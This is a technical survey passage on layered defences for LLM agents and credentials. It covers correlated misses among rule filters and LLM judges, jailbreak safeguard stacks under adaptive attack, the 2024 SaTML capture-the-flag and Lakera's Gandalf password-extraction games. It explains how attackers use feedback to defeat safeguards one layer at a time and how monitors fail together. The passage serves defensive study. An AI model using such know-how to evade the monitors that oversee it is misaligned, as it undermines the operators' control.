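In a common-cause failure, several layers fail at once for one shared reason. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Adding layers gradually reduces the risk from hard attacks, but it cannot bring the total risk below that of a common cause that affects every layer.

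Reliability engineers describe shared failures with the beta factor, which Yang defines as the chance that a common cause takes out the other channels too. Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of attacks, and in a tenth of those misses the cause also disables the other layers. All three layers then miss at least 1% of attacks, compared with 0.1% if they failed independently.

Credential stacks have several likely common causes.

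| Shared cause | How several layers fail at once |
|---|---|
| Model | A judge from the same model family as the agent accepts the argument that fooled the agent |
| Input text | Hostile text reaches both the agent and its judge, or uses a form that neither the input filter nor the output filter can read |
| Training data | Two classifiers learn from the same public list of attacks and miss the kinds it lacks |
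| Configuration | The input filter, output filter and log filter all use one list of live credentials, and a new key is not on it |
| Administrator | Someone with a stolen administrator's login switches off the filters, silences the alarms and widens the broker's permissions |

Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of a message in Telugu, an Indian language, written in Latin letters. If the input classifier cannot parse it, the output classifier probably cannot either, so miss rates measured in English are weak evidence of the miss rates in an Indian deployment.

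Designers can remove some of these causes. Anthropic did so for hostile input text by keeping tool output away from the judge in Claude Code. Knight and Leveson note that hardware engineers search for common failure modes and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make components fail differently. An operator can do the same by listing the layers that each fault in the table would disable.

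### A layer that broke another

The product rule also depends on each layer working as well in the stack as it did alone. In *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) found a case in which adding a layer destroyed the protection.

They hid markers in documents so that an AI service could recognise a stolen file when someone uploaded it. Three methods make changes that a reader would not notice: replacing ordinary spaces with look-alike spaces, inserting invisible characters, and replacing letters with look-alikes from another alphabet. In the fourth, a language model writes the document and encodes the marker in its choice of words. The service needs to recover only one marker to recognise the file, so the markers act as layers.

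Raz and colleagues then put 100 documents for each combination through a clean-up designed to remove hidden markers.

| Markers in the document | Documents recognised after the clean-up |
|---|---|
| Look-alike spaces | 0% |
| Word choice | 98% |
| Word choice, invisible characters and look-alike letters | 97% |
| All four | 0% |

Adding the look-alike spaces reduced recognition after this clean-up from 97% to 0%. The product rule suggests that adding them should make no difference, because they were useless against this clean-up. The clean-up deletes unusual characters. Deleting the invisible ones restores the original text, but the look-alike spaces had replaced real spaces, so deleting them ran the words together. The program that reads the word-choice marker needs the exact original text, so it could no longer decode the marker. When a step before the deletion converted the look-alike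 spaces back to ordinary ones, the service recognised 96% of the same documents.

The study concerns document markers, but safeguards for credentials can interfere with each other too. For example, the decoy sentence that Jawad and Brunel tested made one model leak its system prompt more often in most comparisons. Similarly, a filter that removes suspicious text could remove the evidence that a later judge needs.

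Designers can prevent some interference. Raz and colleagues recommend adding only character changes that the decoder can reverse exactly. The safest approach for a complete stack is to test all the layers together, and to retest after changing any layer or their order. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that an assembled stack of six layers let through 57% of attacks, compared with the 47% predicted from separate tests of its layers.

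Belief in the product rule can also lead people to choose weaker layers. Knight and Leveson report that some advocates of running multiple versions of a program thought each version could be less reliable than a single program would need to be, because the vote among them would compensate. One suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists. An operator who accepts a mediocre filter because there are four other layers behind it is making the same assumption.

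### An attacker who chooses the case

All the rates so far are averages over a mixture of attacks, but an attacker can choose to send only hard ones. In the example with easy and hard attacks, that raises the joint miss rate from 6.8% to about 67%. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe the attacker as a kind of common cause, because an attacker can look for whatever weakness the layers share. Yang's study had no such attacker, and Yang warns operators not to treat its results as evidence of protection against one.

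The attacker does have to find the hard cases first. Each failed attempt takes time and may raise an alarm, and an operator can suspend users after a few blocked attempts. These limits work best if the replies do not reveal which layer blocked an attack. They do little against an attacker who can practise on a separate copy of the model and filters.

The premise is much safer for accidental leaks, such as those from a forgotten debugging line, because nobody is searching for a gap in the filters. For these leaks, an average joint miss rate is a sensible forecast if the operator corrects it for correlation between the layers.

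### Multiplying without independence

There is a version of the multiplication that is always correct. Instead of multiplying the layers' separate miss rates, the operator measures each layer only on the attacks that got past the earlier ones. This suits credentials well because an attack has to go through stages. The attacker must obtain the credential, avoid detection for long enough to use it, and then gain access with it. So

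P(misuse) = P(disclosure) × P(no detection in time | disclosure) × P(access | disclosure and no detection in time)

The vertical bar means "given that". The equation follows from the definition of conditional probability and holds however strongly the stages depend on each other.

Suppose 1,000 attacks lead to 50 disclosures. The operator detects 30 of these and cancels the credentials in time. Of the other 20 credentials, 18 are useless to the attacker because they have expired or require a signature. The attacker gains access in the remaining two cases, a success rate of 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.002.

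A leak detector that misses only 10% of leaks in ordinary tests could still have the 0.4 miss rate used in this example. These leaks have already got past an output filter, so many of them are probably encoded, and the detector reads the same output as the filter. An operator who used 10% instead of 40% would predict one successful attack in 2,000 instead of one in 500.

The last stage is less likely to suffer from this problem. A service that requires a signature rejects a stolen token whether it leaked in plain text, in code or in a log. Its miss rate should be about the same for subtle leaks as for obvious ones, unless the signing key leaked too. This is a good reason to combine filters with proof of possession or short token lifetimes before adding another filter. The administrator's login remains a shared point of failure, since stealing it might let an intruder both read credentials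 and silence the alarms.

Conditional rates are harder to measure because few attacks reach the later layers. If ten disclosures get past the first layers and the next layer stops all ten, its true miss rate for such disclosures could still be as high as about 30%. An operator can collect more cases by testing the later layers on attacks known to get past the earlier ones.

### What a correlated layer adds

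Correlation reduces the benefit of another layer but rarely removes it. With two layers that each miss 10% and a φ of 0.4, the joint miss rate is 4.6%. The second layer therefore stops 54 of every 100 attacks that get past the first. It would stop 90 if the misses were independent, but halving the number of successful attacks may still be well worth the cost. In general, a second layer lowers the miss rate by

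p₁ × (1 − P(second misses | first misses))

This is zero only if the second layer misses everything that the first one misses.

The formula also shows that a less accurate layer can be the better one to add. Suppose the existing layer misses 10% of attacks, and the operator can choose between two additions. One misses 5% of attacks, all of which the existing layer also misses, so the joint miss rate is 5%. The other misses 20%, but independently of the existing layer, so the joint miss rate is 2%.

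### How false alarms add up

An attack succeeds only if every layer misses it, but a harmless request fails if any one layer blocks it, as Yang points out. If layers have false-alarm rates f₁ to fₙ and their false alarms are independent, the stack's rate is

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)

If five layers each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent, together they block 4.9%. A service that receives a million harmless requests a day would block 49,000 of them, compared with 10,000 with one layer. If all five layers flagged the same harmless requests, the rate would stay at 1%. The most diverse layers are the best at stopping attacks, but they can therefore also cause the most false alarms.

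Interference between layers can cancel that benefit of overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave seven layers 100 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Tested separately, the layers each refused between 8 and 39 prompts, covering 60 different prompts in all. If their refusals had been independent, they would have covered about 81, so the layers overlapped considerably. But the assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these 23 to two layers that change how the model answers. One is a system prompt that encourages refusal, and the other has the model answer several altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, the stack refused 398.

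If an operator blocks a request only when two layers both flag it, the false-alarm rates multiply instead of the miss rates. Two layers with independent false-alarm rates of 1% then block only 0.01% of harmless requests. But an attack succeeds if either layer misses it, so two layers that each independently miss 10% of attacks have a combined miss rate of 19%. The judge in Claude Code follows this pattern, which is why its second stage cut false alarms but raised misses.

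## Measurements of whether safeguards fail together

Two studies from 2026 measured how often safeguards around language models miss the same attacks. Yang tested rules and language-model judges that decide whether an agent's action may run. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful answers it would normally refuse. Neither study set out to test credential leaks, although one of Yang's three sets of actions covers secrets and cloud logins.

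### Rules and judges on the same actions

Yang collected 1,119 agent actions, each labelled "allow", "warn" or "block", and counted misses on the 560 labelled "block". Each action went to 174 rules, which search its text for dangerous patterns, and to four judges: GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). No attacker adjusted the actions to get past a layer.

The judges did not receive the short descriptions that people had written for each action, because 126 of the 560 contained a word that revealed the answer. Including them would have hidden errors in one collection, where a DeepSeek judge missed five dangerous actions without the descriptions and none with them.

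Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 actions, or 10.5%. If their misses were independent, they would share about six, or 1.1% of all actions. They shared 29, or 5.2%. The rules were less accurate than either judge and missed 13.4% of actions, but they shared only seven misses with Opus, or 1.3% of all actions, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

| | Of the 59 actions Opus missed | Of the 501 actions Opus stopped |
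|---|---|---|
| Haiku also missed | 29 (49%) | 30 (6%) |
| The rules also missed | 7 (12%) | 68 (14%) |

Haiku was about eight times as likely to miss an action that Opus had missed as one that Opus had caught, while the rules did about equally well on both. As a second layer behind Opus, Haiku would therefore stop about half of the actions Opus misses, and the rules would stop 88%.

The other pairs followed the same pattern. The median φ was 0.34 between two judges and 0.002 between the rules and a judge. A stricter count, which treats sending an action to a person as a miss, gave medians of 0.43 and 0.01.

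### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang also expresses the overlap as a number of layers. The "multiplication-equivalent layers" of a stack are the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate, if each had the stack's typical miss rate:

n = ln P / ln g

Here P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105 and P is 0.052, so the two judges are equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers. For the rules and Opus, g is 0.119 and P is 0.0125, which is equivalent to 2.06 independent layers. This is slightly above 2 because their misses overlap a little less than those of independent layers would.

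Two layers can score above 1 even when the second adds nothing. Suppose one layer misses 5% of attacks and the other misses 50%, including everything the first one misses. The joint miss rate stays at 5%, but g is √(0.05 × 0.5) = 0.158, so the score is ln 0.05 / ln 0.158, or about 1.6. That is the lowest score possible with those miss rates. This floor rises as the layers' miss rates move further apart, so a score means little unless it is compared with its floor.

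On the stricter count, the main results were as follows.

| Stack | Number of layers | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 2 | 1.22–1.44 | 1.02–1.17 |
| Three Claude judges | 3 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 4 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and one judge | 2 | 1.86–2.09 | 1.01–1.09 |

The score measures overlap, not accuracy, so two independent but poor layers would still score 2. In this test, however, combining the rules with one judge also let fewer actions through than combining all four judges. Depending on the judge, the pair missed 7 to 14 of the 560 actions, while the four judges together missed 19.

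### Why independence was still not established

A φ near zero could mean that two layers are independent, or that the test was too small to detect the overlap. To tell these apart, Yang decided before running the test that the rules and a judge would count as independent only if the data ruled out an odds ratio below 0.5 or above 2.

The odds ratio compares the rules' odds of missing an action that Opus missed with their odds of missing one that Opus stopped. Of the 59 actions Opus missed, the rules missed 7 and stopped 52. Of the 501 Opus stopped, the rules missed 68 and stopped 433. The ratio of 7/52 to 68/433 is 0.86, and independent layers would have a ratio of 1. With only seven joint misses, the 90% interval runs from 0.37 to 1.79, so the true ratio could be below 0.5. None of the four pairs of rules and a judge met the standard.

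Such a test would need a much larger collection of dangerous actions. By the usual approximation, the collection would need roughly 2,200 for two independent layers that each miss 10% to pass four times out of five.

Yang had also planned an easier test, which required φ to be below 0.30. All four pairs passed, but so did GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, whose misses clearly overlap, so Yang rightly disregarded the result.

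Combining the three collections may also make the rules look more independent than they are. The rules do worst on a collection where most of the judges do relatively well, which hides some of the overlap within each collection. When Yang compared actions only with others from the same collection, the four odds ratios rose from 0.7–2.2 to 1.7–4.0. All four suggest some overlap, though none is clearly above 1. The median φ was about 0.1 in two of the collections. When layers are accurate, even that much correlation can make the joint miss rate several times the product of their individual miss rates.

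A further test used 558 risky commands from another research team. The rules missed 77% of them, and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. The extent to which the rules and a judge missed the same commands was about halfway between independence and complete overlap. How much the failures of rules and judges overlap therefore depends on the attacks as well as on the kinds of layer.

### Unfamiliar actions

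The rules did well on two of the three collections, but they had an advantage on both. The developers had tuned the rules on the first collection. When an action in the second exposed a gap in the rules, the developers added a rule for it and kept the action in the test.

The rules missed 46 of the 87 dangerous actions (52.9%) in the third collection, which covers cloud identities, secrets, databases, network traffic and software supply chains and is the closest of the collections to a credential deployment. They failed because nobody had written patterns for most of what it contains, not because an attacker was trying to evade them.

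New rules can fill such gaps without improving the stack. Yang added rules for cloud systems, which lowered the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% on the stricter count. But when the rules worked alongside any three of the judges, the stack missed the same actions as before. On the unfamiliar collection, all four judges already stopped every action the new rules caught.

For each of the four possible sets of three judges, Yang counted the dangerous actions that the set missed but another layer would have stopped. Across the four sets, the original rules would have stopped 86, a fourth judge 22, and a crude list of 50 patterns nine, even though the list missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself. An operator choosing a new layer should therefore test it on the attacks that get past the existing layers.

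### When a layer asks a person to decide

The layers could also return "review", which sends the action to a person. GPT-5.5 did this for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, and the other layers did it for between 2 and 17 each. Yang had no data on what a person would have done, so calculated every result twice, and five conclusions differed between the two calculations.

| Conclusion | "Review" counts as a catch | "Review" counts as a miss |
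|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of GPT-5.5 | 1.4%, the best of the judges | 9.8%, similar to other judges |
| φ between GPT-5.5 and other judges | 0.15–0.25, the lowest | At least 0.33, similar to the rest |
| Rules and a judge compared with two judges, on one collection | Clearly better in 6 of 12 comparisons | Clearly better in all 12 |
| Extra actions stopped by adding GPT-5.5 to the Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
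| Equivalent layers, for pairs with GPT-5.5 and pairs of Claude judges | 1.40–1.57 and 1.21–1.32 | 1.34–1.44 and 1.22–1.32 |

Yang describes all five as reversals, though the last three are closer to changes of degree. In all five, counting "review" as a catch made GPT-5.5 look better or more independent than the stricter count did.

The right count depends on how often the person stops the action. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers stopped the same share of the 47 actions that GPT-5.5 referred to them, about 41 would run, and GPT-5.5's effective miss rate would be 8.7%. People may well take more care with an action that a judge has flagged than with a routine permission prompt, but an operator should measure this before counting a human reviewer as a layer.

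A measured miss rate can also become out of date when the model changes. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of actions, but the older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them, and usually only the record of each call showed the switch. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. The overlap in misses was more stable than the miss rates. When Yang repeated the test with fixed model versions, the misses of pairs of judges still overlapped strongly, while those of the rules and a judge did not.

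### Seven safeguards attacked separately

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied safeguards against an attacker who adapts. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, an older open model that is fairly easy to jailbreak. They protected it with seven layers:

- a filter for improbable text
- a check for unusual strings of characters
- a guard model, which is a separate safety classifier
- two activation probes, one reading an early layer of the network and one a middle layer
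- a system prompt that encourages refusal
- an "aggregator", which has the model answer several altered copies of a prompt and returns an answer from the majority

An attack program tried to get harmful answers to 100 requests. It put stock sentences before each request, kept the combinations that worked best and recombined them, trying about 720 candidates per request. It adjusted its search to each safeguard. The researchers ran the whole attack three times.

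Their first measurement tests whether an attacker can achieve the same goals against two different safeguards, using a different prompt for each. Across the 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. This looks like strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

But Alotaibi and Ahmed also compared runs of the attack on the model with no safeguards. Successes in one run correlated with successes in another at an average φ of 0.620. Safeguards cannot explain this correlation, which arises mainly because the attack succeeds often on some requests and rarely on others, so any two runs succeed on many of the same ones. Controlling for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model removed 71% of the average correlation between safeguards.

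Five of the 15 pairs had a φ above this baseline, by at most 0.026. The three comparisons used to set the baseline gave values from 0.564 to 0.658, and the 95% interval for a typical pair was 0.343 wide. These measurements are far too imprecise to detect a difference of 0.026, so no pair clearly exceeds the baseline.

The safeguards fail on many of the same requests, so this result does not show that they are independent. But the experiment cannot show that any two of them share a weakness beyond the difficulty of the requests. A simpler study that compared φ with zero would have suggested a shared weakness in all 15 pairs.

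The six pairs that include the guard model had a φ of only 0.01 to 0.11, mainly because the guard model let through just 3% of the attacks, which left few misses to compare. The guard model did worse in a second test, where a language model rewrote its own prompts after reading the target's replies, with only about 24 candidates per request. This attack got past the guard model 19% of the time, although it was much less successful than the first attack against every other safeguard.

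### The same prompt

The product rule applies only to the second measurement, because it gives every safeguard the same prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed used 800 finished prompts from their attacks. The filter for improbable text and the early probe had a φ of exactly 1, which would normally mean that they share every weakness.

Both layers missed the same prompts because neither blocked any of the 800. The model gave the same answers as it would have without the layers, so the misses were exactly the prompts that worked on the unprotected model. Two filters accidentally switched off would produce the same result. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend always including the unprotected model in such a comparison.

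The middle probe did little better. It blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their plain form, but none of the 300 prompts from the three attacks that targeted it. With a threshold set to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, it also blocked 26% of a set of harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones. A probe for stolen credentials could similarly block many harmless questions about passwords.

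### The assembled stack

For the third measurement, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the whole stack directly. They compared the result with the prediction from the separate attacks on each layer, which was the share of requests where every layer had failed.

| Stack | Best single layer lets through | Predicted for the stack | Measured for the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers, Vicuna | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
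| Six layers without the guard model, Vicuna | 64.7% | 47.3% | 57.3% |
| The same six layers, Llama 2 | 5.3% | 1.3% | 6.3% |

The prediction already allows for overlap between the layers. Multiplying the six separate miss rates on Vicuna would give about 14%, a quarter of the measured 57.3%. The six-layer stack improved on its best single layer on Vicuna, but not on Llama 2, which refuses much more readily. The researchers also attacked four two-layer stacks, and none stopped more attacks than its stronger layer did alone.

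The extra layers caused many more needless refusals. The guard model alone refused 26 of 100 harmless prompts, while the seven-layer stack refused 83, more than the 60 predicted from separate tests. Attack success was 3.0% with the guard model alone and 2.3% with the full stack, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An operator with this model and these layers would be better off using the guard model alone, at least against this attack.

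### What the revision changed

Yang compares the overlap between judges with results from Alotaibi and Ahmed's earlier study of seven jailbreak safeguards, in which φ ranged from 0.30 to 0.75 over 15 pairs. That range comes from an earlier version of the study, and the revised version has a narrower range and a different conclusion.

| | Earlier version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| φ for the 15 pairs | 0.30–0.75 | 0.49–0.65 |
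| Baseline for comparison | 0 | 0.62 |
| Attacks past six layers, predicted and measured | 19% and 0% | 47% and 57% |
| Harmless prompts refused by seven layers, predicted and measured | 52% and 81% | 60% and 83% |

The earlier version relied on one run of the attack and had no baseline from unprotected runs. It also set the filters' thresholds on the same 100 harmless prompts it used to measure false refusals. The revision uses three runs, prevents searches against different safeguards from repeating each other, and sets the thresholds on 805 unrelated instructions.

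In the earlier version, separate tests of the layers made the assembled stack look weaker than it was, because the attack found no prompt that satisfied all six layers at once. In the revision, separate tests made the stack look stronger than it was. The new thresholds probably explain much of this reversal. The check for unusual strings had let through 35% of attacks under the old threshold, but it made no measurable difference under the new one. The revised attacks also start from prompts that already work on the unprotected model. Only the result on false refusals stayed roughly the same.

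This weakens Yang's comparison. The φ values for judges look similar to the older range, but they measure misses on the same input, while the older range measures success at the same goal with different prompts. Yang also took the 0.30 limit for the easier independence test from the bottom of that range, so the limit no longer has a good basis. The main measurements on rules and judges do not depend on this limit.

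### Judges from different companies

Adding a second judge from another company did not measurably reduce overlap in Yang's tests with DeepSeek, which covered two of the three collections. DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 together were worth 1.26 layers on the stricter count, within the range of 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude judges. DeepSeek's pairs with the Claude judges scored about the same.

Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes on other tasks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Having the same developer raised this agreement by only about 2 to 7 percentage points. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more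 often, even when they came from different companies. Replacing two weak judges with two strong ones may therefore lower each judge's miss rate but increase the overlap between their misses.

Kim and colleagues measured whether two wrong models chose the same wrong answer, which does not convert directly into φ. A judge that can only allow or block has one way to miss an attack, so the relevant measure is how often two judges miss the same attack.

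Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured that with nine judges from seven model families. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most often chosen by 100 people. The average φ between the judges' errors was 0.391. Kohli estimated how many independent votes would be worth as much as k correlated ones:

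k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

If the average φ stays the same, the result cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, even with more judges. The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time.

A security stack usually blocks an action if any layer objects, rather than by majority vote, so the relevant figure is how often all nine judges were wrong together. This happened 5.1% of the time. Multiplying their error rates, as if their errors were independent, gives about 0.004%, which is too low by a factor of more than 1,000. The additional judges still helped, because the best single judge was wrong 28.2% of the time and at least one of the other eight was right in about four-fifths of those cases.

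*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the same contrast between a majority and a single objection. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, below the best model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In a legal exam, nobody knows in advance which dissenting model to trust, whereas a stack of safeguards can act on every objection. Doing so also blocks every harmless request that any one judge wrongly flags.

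The studies disagree about how much of the overlap comes from difficult cases. In Kohli's main test, difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the actual majority and an independent one, or 14% with a finer division. Alotaibi and Ahmed attributed 71% of their correlation to difficulty, and Yang's estimates range from 32% to 62%. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the studies defined difficulty. Kohli treated a case as difficult if people disagreed about it, while the other two studies looked at how often models or safeguards failed on it. Kohli's definition may therefore miss difficulties that models share but people do not have.

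Correlations can be even higher when the errors are numerical. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82. It cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable for both models and people, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

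Comparing models' answers may be a better way to choose a second judge than going by its supplier. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts. Answers that share many patterns take up much less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. They then compared the models' mistakes on ten unrelated sets of questions. Agreement on wrong answers, corrected for chance, was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the pairs with the least similar ones. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference (0.141 against 0.139). An operator could run this comparison without access to a model's internals, but Tieman and Markou did not test whether it helps with security judges.

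### What carries over to credentials

We have so far found no study that measures how often filters, classifiers, decoys and signed requests fail together on the same credential attacks, although one may exist. Yang looked at several designs that place checks at different points in an agent and found no measurement of how errors at one point relate to errors at another. Darapaneni and colleagues complain that everyone recommends layers without saying how much each one helps, but their own calculations also use assumed miss rates.

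Two tests of credential safeguards contain enough figures for a rough estimate of whether the safeguards fail together. Apiiro ran two secret scanners on the same settings files. Chauhan and Revankar tested their activation probe, their other monitors and the combination on the same prompt injections.

| Layers | Separate miss rates | Product | Actual joint miss rate | Estimated φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
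| Gitleaks and TruffleHog | 50% and 43% | 21% | 19% | −0.08 |
| Activation probe and the other monitors | 12% and 29% | 3.5% | 6% | 0.17 |

Both estimates are probably too low for a real attack. Apiiro's test leaves out any secrets that Apiiro also missed, which were probably hard for every scanner to find. The second estimate comes from rounded percentages and public attacks that nobody had adapted to the monitors. Still, adding the other monitors to the probe halved the number of missed attacks, a worthwhile improvement but a smaller one than multiplying the separate miss rates would predict.

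The φ values from the two main studies are unsuitable for a credential calculation because they describe particular models, attacks and thresholds, and several changed considerably when the researchers changed one of these. The best-supported result is that judges' failures overlapped strongly across several companies, model versions and tasks. An operator should therefore expect a second judge, even one from another supplier, to stop perhaps half of what the first one misses.

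Combining rules with a judge is promising, but only where the rules cover the deployment's own credentials and commands. Default rules missed more than half of the dangerous actions in the collection that included secrets. An exact-match filter that lists the deployment's live credentials avoids this problem for plain-text leaks. The filter and other output checks would probably miss the same leaks more often when credentials are encoded, but neither main study tested encoded leaks.

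Decoys could fail together with output filters in some cases but not in others. If an attacker has the model encode a decoy key, the encoding may hide it from both the output filter and a detector that searches the output for decoys. But if the attacker decodes the key and tries to log in with it, the login raises an alarm however the key left the system. A study would therefore need to measure alarms from the output detector separately from alarms raised by login attempts.

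φ may be impossible to measure for signed requests, because a service that always requires a signature should reject every stolen token in a test, and φ is undefined for a layer that never misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed had a similar problem with their guard model, which missed too few attacks for a reliable estimate. The remaining risks come from faults such as a stolen signing key or an old address that still accepts unsigned requests. An operator can check for these faults directly, but testing more ordinary attacks would probably not reveal them.

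Operators could measure the other layers themselves, but not from the normal logs of a working stack alone. Once an early layer blocks an attack, the later layers never receive it, so the logs do not show whether those layers would have missed it. In a test environment with fake credentials, an operator can have every layer record its decision without blocking anything, then count the attacks that several layers missed. A second test with blocking switched on would show how the layers affect each other.

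## Whole stacks against attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker can use a system's responses to search for the few attacks that every layer misses.

### What feedback is worth

A padlock with three wheels of ten digits has 1,000 combinations, and someone without the code may have to try them all. If each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, 30 tries are enough.

Feedback about which layer blocked an attack can weaken a stack of defences. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks, independently of one another. Only one random attack in 1,000 gets past all three, so an attacker without feedback needs about 1,000 tries on average. An attacker with feedback can work out how to get past one layer at a time, which takes about ten tries per layer, or about 30 in total. With six layers, the attacker needs about 60 tries with feedback and about a million without it.

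The finished attack gets past every layer in one attempt and may keep working until someone changes the stack. All the layers fail together on that attack, even if φ was 0 for every pair of layers in earlier tests.

This calculation assumes that the attacker can change what one layer detects without triggering another. If a disguise that gets past the filter makes the judge more likely to flag the attack, the search takes longer. But real layers do not always hinder an attacker in this way, and Alotaibi and Ahmed's direct attack on six layers succeeded more often than predicted from separate attacks.

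### What repetition is worth

Even without learning anything, an attacker can succeed by persistence. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, after 100 tries and about 95% after 300. If an extra layer cuts the chance per try to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 1,000 tries to get back to 63%. That would discourage an attacker typing by hand much more than one using a program.

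Attempts are not always independent. If 1% of deployments have a flaw that any attack exposes and the rest have none, a hundred attempts against the same deployment are no more likely to succeed than one. Guo and colleagues recorded a 0.4% success rate and roughly 52 attempts per task against the trained GPT-5-Mini. Independent attempts at that rate would have broken about 19% of tasks, but the actual share was 11.7%, probably because successes clustered on the easier tasks. Learning instead raises an attacker's chances above what independence predicts, since each failure can improve the next attempt.

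### The 2024 competition

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of whole stacks, held at the SaTML conference on trustworthy machine learning. Teams protected a six-character secret in a system prompt. Each team could write instructions for the model, a Python filter, and instructions for a second language model that edited the replies. The organisers accepted 44 of the 72 defences after checking that they did not spoil ordinary answers. The competition used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are long out of date, so its success rates are mainly of historical interest.

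All three winning teams put decoys in the system prompt and used a filter to remove the real secret and simple variations of it. Two teams' filters also changed the capitalisation of the whole reply, which the second model then restored to normal. The secrets mixed capital and small letters, so any secret that had slipped through lost its original capitalisation. A random string of six letters and digits contains about five letters, so an attacker who obtained one without its capitals would typically have 2⁵, or 32, candidates left, but the rules allowed only ten guesses.

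The teams did not rely on the second model for much else. One team found that it made unwanted edits when its instructions became complicated, and another expected adaptive attackers to bypass it.

Attackers broke every defence at least once. Only 5,461 of the 137,063 chats (4%) succeeded, but attackers rarely stopped after one chat. Teams used about 116 chats on average against each defence they attacked, and they got the secret in 610 of the 1,186 pairings of team and defence (51%). If every chat had had an independent 4% chance of success, teams would have got the secret in about 99% of pairings, so some defences must have been much harder to break than others, or some teams much less skilled.

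Attackers also succeeded more often in longer conversations. They succeeded in about 11% of chats where they sent four to seven messages, compared with 3% of chats where they sent one. They may have continued the conversations that were already going well, which would explain part of the difference.

The most successful attackers worked in stages, finding out how each safeguard behaved before getting past it. Decoys stopped misleading them once they noticed the same fake secrets recurring. Some teams used the safeguards to check their answers, because a reply could change when it contained the real secret. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that developers should consider how a safeguard affects the whole system, including what attackers can learn from how it responds.

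The rules favoured attackers in one respect by letting them practise without limit on copies of each defence that held different secrets. Anyone who can open an account with a public chatbot may be able to practise in a similar way, though the operator can watch for this.

### Gandalf

A larger collection of attacks comes from Gandalf, a public game run by the security company Lakera, in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot. *Gandalf the Red*, by Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues at Lakera (2025), analyses 279,675 attacks from October and November 2024.

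The game randomly gave each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three chatbots. One chatbot answered general questions, one summarised text and one discussed only wizards. After two easy levels, players faced three defences in random order: a word filter, a checker that used a second call to the same model, and a long defensive system prompt. The final level combined all three.

Pfister and colleagues scored whole sessions instead of single prompts. Their security score is the share of attackers who never succeed. If an attacker gets the password on the fiftieth try, scoring each prompt separately would give the defence a 98% block rate, even though the password leaked.

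They measured ordinary users separately, by the share of their sessions that finished without a block. An average over all users would depend on how many attackers were in the sample, and could hide when a defence blocks customers as well as attackers.

Everyone who reached the final level had already beaten the three defences separately. Pfister and colleagues report that only 2.9% to 6.4% then beat the combination, depending on the chatbot. These percentages match the number of players who beat the final level divided by the number who qualified for it, so they may count people who never tried as failures. An appendix gives higher success rates per session, from 0% to 42% depending on the model and chatbot, but most players still failed on that count.

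The combination also took more prompts to beat. On the general chatbot running GPT-4, successful players needed an average of 87 prompts for the final level and 34 for the long system prompt, the hardest of the separate defences. With GPT-3.5, the averages were 42 and 28. Nobody beat the final level on the general chatbot with GPT-4o-mini.

To measure overlap, the researchers took the last prompt from each session on the separate defences and sent it to all three. They left out the summarising chatbot and any prompt that a one-line instruction could stop. Only 14.5% of the remaining attacks were blocked by all three defences, but 87% were blocked by at least one.

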